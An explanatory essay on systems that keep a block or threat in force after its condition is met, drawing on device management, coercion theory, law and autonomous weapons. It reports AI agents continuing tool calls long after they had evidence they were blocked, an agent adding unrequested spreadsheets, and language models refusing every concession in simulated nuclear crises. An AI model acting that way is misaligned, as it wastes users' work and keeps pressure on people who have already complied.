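# AI agents and automated systems that fail to stand down once their conditions are met

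## What a conditional demand is and how it should end

A conditional demand is a demand backed by a consequence that one side will impose or maintain until the other side complies. For example, an employer's device-management service detects that a laptop runs an old version of Windows, blocks it from company email, and sends its owner a request to update. The owner installs the update that evening, but the next morning the laptop still cannot open email, and a second request for the same update arrives.

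Microsoft's Intune service works this way. An administrator sets a minimum operating system version. Intune marks any device below it as noncompliant, and a linked service can then block that device from email and other company resources. The administrator can also have Intune email the owner at intervals until the device complies.

The hold is the measure that stays in force in the meantime, here the block. A hold can also be a halt, a penalty or a threat that still stands. Microsoft's *Check access from Company Portal app for Windows* describes such a threat, a status in which the owner still has access but will lose it unless the laptop is fixed by a given date. Compliance occurs when the other side meets the stated condition, whether or not the system has detected it, so in the example compliance came in the evening. Release means ending the hold and withdrawing the demand because the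 other side has met the condition. Both are required, so a service that unblocked the laptop but kept sending reminders would not have completed the release.

A false hold is one that continues after the condition has been met, and a false release is one that happens when the condition has not been met. If compliance comes at time *c* and release at a later time *r*, the release delay is *r* − *c*, and the hold is false throughout that interval. Nearly every release therefore follows a false hold, even if it lasts only a few seconds. The acceptable delay depends on how much the hold harms the people under it.

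Network administrators, stock exchanges and scholars of war have each encountered false holds separately, but no single field studies them. The problem now also arises with language-model agents. These are programs in which a large language model repeatedly chooses actions, such as sending emails or running commands, to pursue a goal.

### The five steps of a release

A release depends on five steps, in this order:

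1. Whoever makes the demand states the condition so that someone can check it.
2. The system detects compliance.
3. The system's record changes from "not met" to "met".
4. A rule turns the changed record into a decision to release.
5. The system undoes the measure and tells the other side.

An administrator can easily check whether a laptop meets a minimum version number, but one who demands "Keep the laptop secure" can always find something more to ask for. The economist Thomas Schelling describes the same problem in threats between states in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. "Stop where you are" is simple, while "Go back" raises the question of how far, and "Cooperate" has no natural end. He adds that the side applying pressure is tempted to change its aims midway. If the demand grows after the other side has met it, the hold is false by the original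 condition, even if the new condition is reasonable.

Someone can also comply without any check registering it. In *How to Check and Remediate Windows Device Compliance*, Stanford University IT tells owners who encrypt a laptop that they must restart it before its compliance status will update. An owner who encrypts the disk but skips the restart stays blocked, despite having done what the university asked. Other checks don't run until the device next contacts the server, although *Intune client-driven compliance evaluation for Windows devices*, by the software firm Patch My PC, describes a newer feature that requests a fresh check when certain settings change.

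The record is a separate point of failure, partly because there may be more than one. In *Device In Azure AD showing as not compliant*, a Microsoft forum post, an administrator posting as colinkitchen (2023) reported that sign-ins failed on devices that Intune listed as compliant but Azure AD, the directory that governs sign-in, listed as noncompliant. One workaround was to give a device a rule it could not satisfy, wait until both records listed it as noncompliant, and then remove the rule, after which both changed to compliant. The administrator had not found the cause. Forum posts are weaker evidence than a vendor's fault report, but another user described a similar block in October 2025.

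Even when a system correctly records that its condition has been met, it needs a rule for lifting the block, and the simplest failure is that nobody wrote one. In a language-model agent, that rule may be only the model's choice of next action, which can lag well behind the evidence in the agent's logs. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave agents running on eight models software bugs to repair and planted an obstacle in each environment, such as a source folder that the agent had no permission to change. Where only outside help could remove the obstacle, the agents gathered enough evidence of this in 98.6% of runs, after 7.5 steps on average. They then made about 39 more tool calls on average, and 34.0% continued until they reached the 80-step limit. Nobody was complying with a demand in these tasks, so the figures are not rates of false hold, but they make it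 likely that an agent can have proof of compliance and still keep making its demand.

The signal that the rule depends on also matters. *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, a 2026 survey of 17 agent frameworks, recorded where each one gets its signal to continue or stop. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, the signal is the form of the model's own output. The loop ends when the model produces a final text and calls no tools. In LlamaIndex, an explicit event in the surrounding program can end the loop. When the signal is the model's output, a demand can continue after its condition is met simply because the model writes one more message.

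Undoing the measure can fail if the measure has gone too far. Intune lets an administrator retire a noncompliant device instead of just blocking it. This removes all company data, and an owner who updates the laptop afterwards has to enrol it again. A failure to tell the other side that the measure has ended can be harder to notice. If the block is lifted but nobody tells the owner, they may spend another day working from a phone.

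### Deterrence and compellence

Schelling's chapter distinguishes deterrence from compellence, which explains why release matters more for some threats than for others. Deterrence aims to keep the other side from starting something, and threatens punishment if it acts. Compellence, a term he coined, aims to make the other side do something, and often requires punishment "until the other acts, rather than if he acts". In his example, a driver who parks across a road deters, leaving the oncoming driver to decide whether to collide. A driver who wants the parked car to move has a harder job, because he must build up so much speed that only the parked driver can avert the crash.

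When deterrence works, the side making the threat has nothing to switch off, and the mines can stay in the ground. Compellence usually starts with the pressure already on, so the side applying it has to end it even after complete success. Schelling concludes that this side must be able to stop or reverse its action when the other side complies, "or else there is no inducement".

One of his cases resembles the blocked laptop. In June 1945, French forces under Charles de Gaulle were occupying part of northern Italy, contrary to Allied plans. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew from the Aosta Valley, and the message worked. If de Gaulle had expected the cut-off to continue after a withdrawal, it would have given him no reason to withdraw, so in that sense release is part of the threat.

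An assurance is the promise, stated or implied, that compliance will prevent or end the punishment. Schelling holds that every coercive threat needs one, even a deterrent threat. "One more step and I shoot" implies that the speaker will not shoot if the other person stops. Each day that one side stays back and the other does not shoot helps demonstrate a deterrent assurance. A compellent assurance is harder to demonstrate in advance, and a target who doesn't believe it may as well defy the demand.

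Compellence is also difficult when the demand is for lasting good behaviour, because no single moment counts as compliance. Schelling's example is a six-week bombing campaign that is supposed to stop once the enemy has been quiet for six months. He suggests a pledge, a hostage, or a measure that the coercer can resume if the behaviour lapses. Resumable measures suit automated holds because software can easily reimpose a block. Intune works similarly. A device that has regained access must report its status at least every 30 days by default, or the service treats it as noncompliant again.

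Courts make a distinction much like Schelling's. The US Department of Justice's *Tests Distinguishing Between Civil and Criminal Contempt* contrasts criminal contempt, for which a judge may impose a fixed prison term, with coercive civil contempt, which is mainly meant to get the person to comply with the court's order. The US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit repeats an old saying that someone jailed for civil contempt carries "the keys of his prison in his own pocket". If that person obeys the order and is still kept in jail, he is under a false hold. Someone who repents on the second day of a fixed sentence is not, because nobody made repentance the condition of release.

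International law has a written release rule for countermeasures. These are otherwise unlawful steps, such as freezing assets, that an injured state takes to make another state stop a breach and repair the damage. Under Article 53 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), the injured state must end them as soon as the other state has complied. The International Law Commission's commentary, *Countermeasures*, covers several of the steps that a release needs, including a prior demand and measures that are reversible as far as possible. It also describes a halfway stage, in which the injured state suspends its measures once the wrongful act has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides.

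Language models can make compellent threats too. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. Over 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. Experiments in which models rarely give way can show little about what the threatening side does once its demand is met.

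### Shutdown resistance and early stopping

A false hold is easy to confuse with shutdown resistance, in which a system interferes with its operator's attempt to switch it off. In the laptop case, the operator has not ordered a shutdown. The block would probably lift at once if an administrator overrode it, and a stale database entry is enough to explain why it stayed. A system that resists shutdown may be making no demand of anyone. One system could do both, but a false hold alone is not evidence of resistance.

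Stopping too early is the opposite mistake, and research on it mostly concerns how an agent ends its own task. *Diagnosing with Insights*, a 2026 paper on agent failures, defines "premature termination" as stopping before the required end conditions are met, and "termination miss" as continuing to act after giving the final answer. A termination miss is more like a false hold, but the agent ends a task with its own answer, while it has to find out whether someone else has complied with a demand. *Are We There Yet?*, a 2026 study of agents that operate desktop programs for blind users, describes a termination miss in which an agent created the new Excel sheet a user wanted, never signalled that it was done, and kept adding sheets. Agents failed to recognise the end, by stopping either too early or too late, in 19.1% of that study's partly completed attempts (410 of 2,148).

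In one condition of Chen and colleagues' benchmark, the reported bug is absent from the start, and the right response is to check and say so. This is closer to a demand that has already been met. Giving the agents a tool for handing a problem to a human produced no significant improvement in this condition. On obstacles that did need outside help, the tool cut the share of runs that hit the step limit from 34.0% to 6.7%.

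However, in ten runs with temporary faults, agents with the tool handed over a problem that a retry would have cleared. Making it harder for agents to stop also has drawbacks. *When May an Agent Stop?*, a 2026 paper on evidence-based stopping, compared an ordinary controller with one that let an agent finish only when it had evidence of completion. Unsupported early stops fell from 40 of 66 runs to none, but the paper notes that the reduction was "not free". Designing a hold involves the same tradeoff. Requiring more proof before unblocking a laptop guards against releasing it before its owner has complied, but it can lengthen the wait for every owner who already has.

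### Holds without a threat

Some holds involve no stated threat. A stock exchange that halts trading in a share after a sharp price move is not threatening anyone, and a firewall that blocks an address after repeated failed logins may send no message. A trading halt may not even have an opposing party in the usual sense. The condition for resuming may be that a set time has passed or that buying and selling have become orderly again, and compliance then means only that the condition has been met.

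Trading halts belong with the other cases because ending them takes the same steps. Someone has to define when trading may resume, and a system has to detect that the moment has come, update its record, apply the rule, reopen the market and tell the traders. Unlike the other cases, a halt involves no bargaining. Nobody imposes it to change a particular trader's mind, so lifting it late does not undermine an incentive, although the delay still harms the people waiting to trade.

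A silent network block is between a halt and a threat. Schelling calls a blockade "comparatively passive" because it does little harm on the first day and leaves the decision to the other side. A block on a laptop can put the same kind of pressure on its owner if the owner can work out what would end it. An owner who sees only "access denied" can comply only by luck.

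## Why a threat needs a believable promise to stop

A target that expects punishment even after complying has little reason to comply, so a system that fails to stand down once its conditions are met harms the threatener as well as the target. The threatener may get what it wanted once, but anyone who learns what happened has less reason to give in next time.

The political scientist Pauly (2025) gives an example from ransomware in *The Art of Coercion*. In May 2017 hackers linked to North Korea encrypted the files on 230,000 computers in 150 countries and demanded $300 to $600 to unlock them. They made little effort to restore anyone's files, and a week later only about 300 victims had paid, just over 0.1%. Some of the others probably had backups or nothing worth saving, so doubt that paying would recover the files can't explain every refusal. But one victim in Shanghai did give that doubt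 as the reason for not paying.

### The target's choice

Suppose that complying costs the target *c* (now a cost, not a time) and that the punishment does harm *h*. The target expects punishment with probability *p* if it defies and *q* if it complies. Defiance then has an expected cost of *p* × *h*. Compliance costs *c* for certain, plus *q* × *h* for the chance of punishment anyway. A target that wants the smaller expected loss will comply only if

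*c* < (*p* − *q*) × *h*

The table works this out for a target whose cost of complying is 30.

| Situation | *p* | *q* | *h* | Expected cost of defying | Expected cost of complying | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release usually follows compliance | 0.9 | 0.1 | 100 | 90 | 40 | Comply |
| Release often fails | 0.9 | 0.65 | 100 | 90 | 95 | Defy |
| Release often fails, harsher punishment | 0.9 | 0.65 | 200 | 180 | 160 | Comply |
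| Release often fails, certain punishment for defiance | 1.0 | 0.65 | 100 | 100 | 95 | Comply |
| The same, but release fails more often | 1.0 | 0.75 | 100 | 100 | 105 | Defy |

With *p* at 0.9 and *h* at 100, the target no longer gains by complying once *q* reaches 0.6. A harsher punishment can make up for an unreliable promise to stop, and Pauly likewise argues that targets accept more risk of being punished despite complying when the threat is more severe. However, if *q* equals *p*, no punishment is harsh enough, because the target is equally likely to be punished whether or not it complies.

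In the rule, *q* is an automated system's false-hold rate. If a program punishes everyone whose record is marked "not met", and that record is wrong for 65% of the people who have complied, *q* is 0.65. False releases lower *p*. If the program releases one defier in ten, *p* is 0.9. Delayed release has the same effect as a higher *q*. If a month-long block does 100 units of harm, spread evenly, and always continues for three days after compliance, each person who complies suffers about 10 units, the same average harm as with a *q* of 0.1.

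Strictly, *p* and *q* are the target's beliefs, so a false-hold rate that nobody knows about won't discourage anyone yet. A target may also overestimate the rate after one bad experience.

Economists use the same rule for crime, with the gain from an offence in place of *c*. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, show that if people care only about expected money, punishing one more innocent person weakens deterrence as much as acquitting one more guilty person. If people are risk-averse, wrongful punishment weakens deterrence more. In two laboratory experiments, participants decided whether to steal from one another under different probabilities of each error. Both errors weakened deterrence, wrongful punishment more so. The difference disappeared when the expected utility of stealing was held constant, so it did not seem to come from a special dislike of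 injustice.

A system that demands more proof before releasing anyone can therefore end up with less compliance, if the extra false holds discourage compliance more than the avoided false releases would have. However, Rizzolli and Stanca also report Ehrlich's 1982 point that convicting an innocent person can strengthen deterrence if onlookers believe the person is guilty. A false hold could have the same effect on people who don't know that its target complied.

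### The assurance dilemma

Even powerful states often fail at coercion. Pauly cites counts in which US threats succeeded 18% to 31% of the time. The usual explanation is that targets think the threat is a bluff or the punishment is bearable. Pauly argues that targets also defy threats they believe, because they expect to be punished even if they comply.

He calls the underlying problem the assurance dilemma. Making a coercer's threat more credible tends to make its promise to stop less credible. A stronger army makes the coercer more likely to punish a target that defies it, but also leaves less to restrain the coercer once the target complies. In the table, this is the move from the fourth row to the fifth, where a rise in *q* cancels the benefit of making punishment certain.

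Some coercers punish a target that has complied because they never meant to stop. Japan kept diplomats talking to the United States in 1941 after it had decided on war. Others want to make an example of the target. In 1975, after Cambodia seized the American ship *Mayaguez*, Henry Kissinger pressed for air strikes even once the crew's release was secured.

A sincere coercer can also end up punishing compliance, and Pauly offers remedies for three of the ways this happens. In one, the coercer attaches several demands to the same punishment, so meeting one demand brings no relief. South Africa's leaders, for example, expected sanctions over apartheid to continue even if they gave way on nuclear weapons. The remedy is to give each demand its own punishment, which the coercer can lift separately.

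Others besides the coercer may also be able to punish the target. In 1757 a French general accepted the surrender of a British fort, but his Native allies, whose only pay was to be plunder, attacked the retreating column. Pauly calls such actors spoilers, and advises coercers to win them over or keep them out of the bargaining. Finally, a concession can reveal wrongdoing that the coercer did not know about and provoke further punishment. The coercer can address this by showing the target what it already knows. In 2003 Britain and the United States shared intelligence with Libya about its secret nuclear purchases before it agreed to give up the programme.

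These remedies also help show that a coercer is sincere, since one that plans to punish anyway has little reason to adopt them. But they don't cover every failure. In 1940 a German commander threatened to bomb Rotterdam unless it surrendered. The city surrendered and he ordered the raid called off, but the order reached the air base too late, and the bombers dropped sixty tons of explosives. Pauly leaves organisational failures like this to future research, but of his examples this one is closest to a false hold in software, because the commander's decision to stop did not reach the people carrying out the threat in time.

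Some threats avoid the dilemma because compliance makes them useless. In 2016 Turkey threatened to send Syrian refugees into Europe unless the European Union paid towards their care. Once the money was being spent on housing and feeding the refugees in Turkey, Turkey had much less of a threat left to carry out.

### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

Of the four countries Pauly studies in detail (South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran), Iraq best shows a target giving up on compliance. Saddam Hussein recorded meetings with his advisers, and US forces captured the tapes in 2003, so historians can follow much of the reasoning.

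After the Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It tied relief from sanctions to cooperation with inspectors. Iraq secretly destroyed its stocks and many of the records, and declared only what it thought the inspectors already knew. Its leaders feared that a full confession would give the United States a pretext to attack. The secrecy later left Iraq unable to prove it had disarmed.

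By August 1991 Saddam was complaining to his advisers that he had given up everything and received "not even a piece of bread". In November 1993 Iraq accepted long-term monitoring, hoping for immediate sanctions relief, but did not get it. The next year Saddam moved troops towards Kuwait to try to force the relief, then backed down.

In August 1995 Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who knew the weapons programmes well, fled to Jordan. Iraq assumed he would tell the inspectors everything, so it put boxes of documents in a henhouse on his farm and hinted to the inspectors that they should look there. The CIA concluded in 2004 that Iraq had genuinely been trying to come clean. But at the time, the disclosures convinced Western governments that Iraq was good at hiding things, because they included work on biological bombs and warheads that the UN had not suspected.

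US officials then made compliance look pointless. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Saddam told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". In terms of the rule, *q* had risen to equal *p*, while inspections were still a burden on Iraq. Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998, and the United States and Britain bombed it that December.

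The sanctions look like a false hold if one considers only disarmament, which Iraq had largely completed. But for years Iraq had not given an honest account of its programmes, so the inspectors had good reason to doubt it. Albright's statement is stronger evidence of a false hold because it separated the sanctions from the weapons altogether.

Missing assurance is not the only explanation. Congress made Saddam's removal official US policy in October 1998, and Pauly accepts that from then on the demand itself may have been too large for him to meet. Pauly also reports two cases that go against his theory. Saddam readmitted inspectors in November 2002, when he had little reason to expect mercy, and Iran scaled back its nuclear weapons work in 2003 without any assurance. The compliance rule can explain both, since the threatened harm was enormous and Iraq had little left to hide. This flexibility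 is also a weakness, because the rule can explain almost any decision after the fact unless someone measures *p*, *q* and *h* separately.

### Power and a reputation for restraint

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro measured beliefs corresponding to *p* and *q* in an experiment reported in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021). They argue that power strengthens threats and weakens assurances, so a powerful state needs a reputation for restraint, which it earns by keeping its agreements and making no further demands of those who comply.

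In March 2018, 1,028 US respondents read a story set in 2025 in which China demands that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan. China threatens to pressure US forces in the region if the United States refuses. Some respondents read that China was the stronger military power there, others that the United States was. Separately, some read that China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam, others that it had pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents then rated how likely China was to contest the US presence if the United States refused, and how likely if it gave in.

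On five-point scales, Chinese superiority raised belief in the threat by about 0.40 points and lowered belief in the assurance by about 0.18. The kept agreement raised belief in the assurance by about 0.34, left belief in the threat almost unchanged, and made respondents about 13% less willing to resist. A reputation for restraint therefore seems to make the assurance more believable without weakening the threat, which is what a coercer facing Pauly's dilemma needs.

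Power still helped China overall, because it added more to the credibility of the threat than it took from the credibility of the assurance. Cebul and colleagues suggest that this depends on the starting point. The median respondent thought China as likely as not to carry out its threat, which left room for *p* to rise. If punishment already looks nearly certain, more power can add little to *p* but may still raise *q*. They did not test this, and members of the public imagining a crisis may not behave like governments in one. The assurance question was also about renewed pressure later, which is a little different from a punishment that never ends.

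Evidence from actual bargaining on reputation is mixed, with a bad record making it harder, but not impossible, to reassure the other side. In *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, Pauly (2025) notes that Iran refused a new nuclear deal after the United States broke the previous one and reimposed sanctions. Yet Iran had agreed to the earlier deal in 2015, four years after Western governments helped overthrow the Libyan leader who had given up his own programme.

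### What automation changes

Automation can make a threat more believable because a program carries it out regardless of the consequences. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested this with British members of parliament and two samples of the British public, using an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia. Russian nuclear threats backed by an automated launch system were sometimes more credible or effective than those that left the decision to humans, though the evidence was "somewhat inconsistent".

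Members of the public, but not the politicians, also thought automation was more likely to cause accidental nuclear use. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that this fear might help the coercer by making the situation seem more dangerous. Under the compliance rule, the fear helps only if giving in reduces the danger. If an accident is equally likely whether or not the target complies, the risk raises *p* and *q* by the same amount and gives the target no extra reason to comply.

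A fixed release rule can make a promise to stop more believable. A program that unblocks any laptop reporting the required version of Windows does not add new demands or keep the laptop blocked as a warning to others. The promise still depends on the administrator's willingness to leave the rule alone. It is even less believable from a language-model agent that chooses each message afresh, since the agent may raise its demand after a concession.

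But a fixed rule also removes the discretion to correct an error. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) observes that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene, which gives people a reason to hand them to AI agents. This also makes a mistaken commitment harder to stop. For example, if an owner has encrypted a laptop but not restarted it, a technician can see what happened and lift the block, but a program that relies on the laptop's reported status cannot.

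Whether automation helps depends on whether a program would punish people who comply less often than staff would. Suppose, for illustration, that staff using their own judgement would keep punishing 20% of the people who comply, and a program would do so by mistake in 5% of cases. The program then makes the promise to stop more believable. If it makes the mistake in 65% of cases and nobody can correct it, the target in the table should defy. Staff who could correct four in five of those errors would bring *q* down to 0.13, and complying would again be the target's better choice. But if staff can also excuse people who haven't complied, *p* falls, so the power to override has its own assurance dilemma, because it can weaken the threat while making the promise more believable. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) discusses escrow and similar commitment devices, which are another way to make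 a promise binding.

Pauly notes that sanctions, unlike threatened force, end only if the state that imposed them acts to lift them. A program's block on a laptop also stays in place until the program lifts it, so the punishment continues if the program crashes or misses a message.

Both Pauly and Cebul et al. write about states, so applying their conclusions to machines is an inference. The compliance rule should carry over most easily, because it needs only a target that compares the consequences of complying and refusing and has some idea of how often release fails. Entangled demands and spoilers have plausible counterparts in software. A laptop with two faults may stay blocked after its owner fixes one, and a second system may keep blocking a device that the first has cleared. The link between power and distrust is less certain to carry over, because it rests on the fear that a strong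 state will exploit a concession, and a fixed program cannot decide to do that.

Language-model agents can also be threatened. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) includes a prompt that tells an agent to maximise expected utility, ignore threats that are not credible or do too little harm, and always give in to highly effective ones. Credibility corresponds to *p* and harm to *h*. An agent that considered only *p* and *h* would give in even when *q* was 0.65, accepting an expected loss of 95 to avoid one of 90.

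## Recognising compliance: surrender and payment

A system can rarely be certain that the other side has complied. It has to decide whether a signal, such as raised hands or an entry in a payment record, is good enough to act on. It can stand down when the other side has not complied (a false release) or fail to stand down when it has (a false hold). Making one mistake rarer usually makes the other more common.

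### When the evidence is good enough

Let *s* be the probability, on the evidence so far, that the other side has complied. Let *R* be the cost of a false release and *H* the cost of a false hold, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If the system releases, it is wrong with probability 1 − *s*, so the expected cost is (1 − *s*) × *R*. If it keeps the hold, it is wrong with probability *s*, and the expected cost is *s* × *H*. Releasing is cheaper when

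(1 − *s*) × *R* < *s* × *H*

which rearranges to

*s* > *R* / (*R* + *H*)

Suppose that a false release does nine times as much harm as a false hold, so *R* = 9 and *H* = 1. The threshold is then 9/10, and the system should release only if the probability of compliance is above 90%. At 80%, the expected harm is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 from releasing and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from holding, so the hold should stay in force even though the other side has probably complied.

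With the losses reversed, the threshold falls to 10%. At *s* = 0.2, the expected loss is 1.8 from keeping the hold and 0.8 from releasing, so the system should release the person even though they have probably not complied. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses, so doubling both does not change it.

The system can often check again before it decides, although the rule assumes it must decide now. In the first example, with *s* at 0.8, a check that settled the question would prevent an average loss of 0.8, so it is worth making if the check itself causes a smaller loss. Part of the loss from a slow check falls on people who have already complied, because the hold continues in the meantime.

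*H* is easy to set too low because most of the harm from a false hold falls on people who had no say in setting the threshold. *H* should include their losses as well as the damage to the assurance.

### Feigned compliance

A signal is useful only if people who have complied give it more often than people who haven't. Suppose half the people under a hold have complied, and 95% of those give the signal. If a share *f* of the others fake it, the probability that someone giving the signal has complied is 0.95 / (0.95 + *f*).

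| Non-compliers who fake the signal (*f*) | Probability that a signaller has complied | Decision if *R* = 9, *H* = 1 | Decision if *R* = 1, *H* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | Release | Release |
| 20% | 0.83 | Keep the hold | Release |
| 50% | 0.66 | Keep the hold | Release |
| 95% | 0.50 | Keep the hold | Release |

In the last row, the signal is worthless because it leaves the probability at the system's initial 50%. Under the stricter threshold, the signal stops working much earlier, once about one non-complier in ten fakes it. From then on, people who complied stay under the hold because others fake the signal.

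The amount of faking also depends on the threshold. If a signal reliably gets people released, more of them have a reason to fake it, so a lenient rule may work well at first and then stop working. One remedy is a signal that is hard to give without complying. Another is a release that the system can easily reverse, which lowers *R* and therefore the amount of proof needed.

### Surrender to an autonomous weapon

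Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. When it meets an enemy soldier, the hold is the standing threat of attack, compliance is surrender, and release means not attacking. *R* is the harm done by an enemy who only pretended to surrender, and *H* is the death of someone who had stopped fighting.

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. This includes a person who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", provided that they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. The protection applies when the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, that the person is out of the fight, so it does not depend only on what the attacker believes. Article 40 also forbids fighting on the basis that there will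 be no survivors.

Neither article sets a probability threshold for recognising surrender. Their wording places responsibility on both the person surrendering ("clearly") and the attacker ("should"), and much of the dispute about autonomous weapons concerns how to divide that responsibility.

The philosopher Sparrow (2015) argued in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* that machines would have difficulty recognising surrender even where they could reliably tell military targets from civilian ones. His first reason is that surrender is harder to detect than a target. A weapon can recognise a submarine by its sound, and it might detect soldiers by looking for body heat within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a gun. To recognise surrender, it must also determine what those soldiers are doing, perhaps through smoke, and whether they have dropped their weapons and left cover.

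His second reason is that signals of surrender depend on context. They vary between countries and between types of unit, so Sparrow thinks recognising one means recognising three intentions behind it. Someone who surrenders intends to stop fighting and submit to the enemy's control, intends the enemy to see this, and intends to make it unreasonable for the enemy to miss it.

Feigned surrender makes recognising surrender even harder. It is a form of perfidy, the abuse of the laws of war to gain a military advantage. If a weapon could not detect it, soldiers could surrender whenever the weapon came near and start fighting again once it had left. Even a weapon that detected a false surrender would have to determine whether the same unit's next one was sincere.

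Machines also can't take prisoners. Sparrow thinks that soldiers who surrender to one, with no crewed unit nearby to take them into custody, could rightfully rejoin the war after a reasonable time. He worries that armies would then suspect every surrender to a machine, which he says would be disastrous. This is the outcome in the last row of the table, and it could happen even if no one lied.

Sparrow leaves open how reliable a machine would have to be. It might have to match the actual record of human soldiers, who are sometimes careless, or the record of soldiers who make every reasonable effort to check, or it might have to be nearly perfect, because people who have surrendered have a right not to be attacked at all. He argues that anyone who judges the rules of war by their consequences should accept the first standard, because a machine that beats real soldiers would kill fewer people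 who have surrendered. In 2015 he expected that machines would take some years to meet even this standard in many settings.

He also considers having a human approve attacks as a way around the problem. If every attack needed approval, the weapon would be useless where communications fail or events move too fast for people. Asking only in doubtful cases would not be enough, because the most dangerous error is failing to detect a surrender, and the weapon would not flag that case as doubtful.

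Another option is a radio beacon that troops could switch on to surrender. This would replace an ambiguous gesture with a signal that any machine could read, and Sparrow finds it plausible for ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles. But irregular fighters are unlikely to have beacons. The scheme would also work only if other ways of surrendering to a machine were no longer valid, so a soldier with a broken beacon could not surrender to a machine.

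He favours limiting autonomous weapons to kinds of warfare in which surrender is easy to see or rare. Tank crews who surrender typically turn the turret backwards, open the hatches and stand on or beside the vehicle. A submarine can surface and fly a white flag while its crew comes out on deck. These signals are large and fairly standard, and they are probably harder to exploit than a raised hand, because a crew standing outside its tank can't readily fire the gun.

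### The time between launch and impact

Much of Sparrow's argument depends on how long a weapon operates after launch. He describes a weapon as being on a "tight leash" if it strikes soon after launch, at one of a few targets that a person has just observed. That person can check for surrender, so the weapon doesn't need to. He compares such a weapon to a torpedo, which may run for up to forty minutes at maximum range. Sparrow says that if the target surrenders during the run and the torpedo sinks it anyway, the result is a tragedy but not a war crime.

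A weapon on a "long leash" might be an underwater drone that hunts all military shipping across a wide area. By the time it finds a ship, the ship is more likely to have surrendered, and nobody has looked at that particular ship to check.

The risk of attacking a target that has surrendered depends on how many targets have surrendered as well as on how good the sensor is. Suppose a weapon fails to notice half of all surrenders. If one target in 1,000 surrenders between launch and impact, the weapon will wrongly attack one target in 2,000. If one target in 20 has surrendered by the time a long-running weapon with the same sensor finds it, that weapon will wrongly attack one in 40. Sparrow notes that the risk does not keep growing in proportion to time, because the other side eventually takes surrendered troops into custody and they leave the battlefield.

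He concludes that a weapon unable to recognise surrender is still permissible on a tight leash, and in roles where surrender seldom arises, such as attacks on submerged submarines or aircraft in flight. He is undecided about weapons on a long leash. If the risk is low enough, perhaps the person who launches the weapon can accept responsibility for it. The law does not prohibit modern anti-tank mines, which can't recognise surrender either.

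However, the duty to take precautions may be owed to each person attacked, in which case a low average risk does not satisfy it. Knowingly sending out a weapon that can't recognise surrender also resembles an order to take no prisoners, though the sender may sincerely wish that the weapon could recognise it. Sparrow thinks the answer depends on whether the law requires armies to protect the opportunity to surrender or only forbids them to deny it deliberately.

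### The dispute over surrender since 2015

The perception part of this argument is more than a decade old. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that the law requires less than the critics suppose. On his reading, the person surrendering must make the intention clear, and the attacker has no duty to discover hidden intentions. Soldiers can lay down their arms and raise their hands, hoist a white flag or say that they surrender, and ships can lower their flags. Wood adds that aircraft can waggle their wings, whereas Sparrow held that aircraft had no widely agreed signal.

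Wood also points out that the accepted gestures involve giving up the means to fight, which partly answers the worry about feigned surrender. A soldier who has put down a rifle is more likely to be sincere, and is less dangerous if he isn't, so the gesture raises *s* and lowers *R*.

His claim that machines can reliably recognise these gestures has less support. He says some existing weapons already do so, but the example in his notes is a group of South Korean defence systems that "are claimed" to demand surrender and recognise several signs of it. He gives no error rate for these systems.

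Wood argues more broadly that legality depends on the attack rather than the weapon. A bomb can't recognise surrender, yet dropping one may be lawful. An infantryman clearing a trench can see and hear who is out of the fight and must not attack them. A pilot strafing the same trench usually can't tell, and the law does not require him to. A commander should therefore ask whether a particular machine is good enough for a particular mission.

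He does accept that a weapon sure to kill every enemy soldier would break the rule against leaving no survivors. So autonomous weapons arguably need some minimal ability to recognise people who are out of the fight, or commanders must use them in ways that avoid the problem, such as single strikes. The second option is close to Sparrow's tight leash.

Wood notes that feigned surrender is illegal, but that doesn't help a sensor detect it. A weapon that spared everyone with raised hands would still respect genuine surrenders, even if the enemy often fooled it. For such a weapon, feigning is mainly a military problem, but it endangers people who surrender sincerely if commanders respond by demanding more proof.

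The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, takes a much stricter view of weapons aimed at people. Its October 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, stresses that there is no single agreed way to surrender. For instance, France and Belgium regard a white flag as a surrender, while the United States and Canada regard it as a request to negotiate. A sensor might also fail to distinguish a soldier laying down a weapon from one about to shoulder it.

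The ICRC is also concerned about timing, because a soldier's status can change within seconds, but whoever activates an autonomous weapon has to judge in advance whether every strike it might make will be lawful. The organisation finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons could target people without a significant risk of violations. It warns that using them in large numbers, such as in swarms, could leave no survivors.

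The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that attack people directly, and to limit the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It says armed forces already use these weapons mostly against objects, and nearly always with a supervisor who can intervene.

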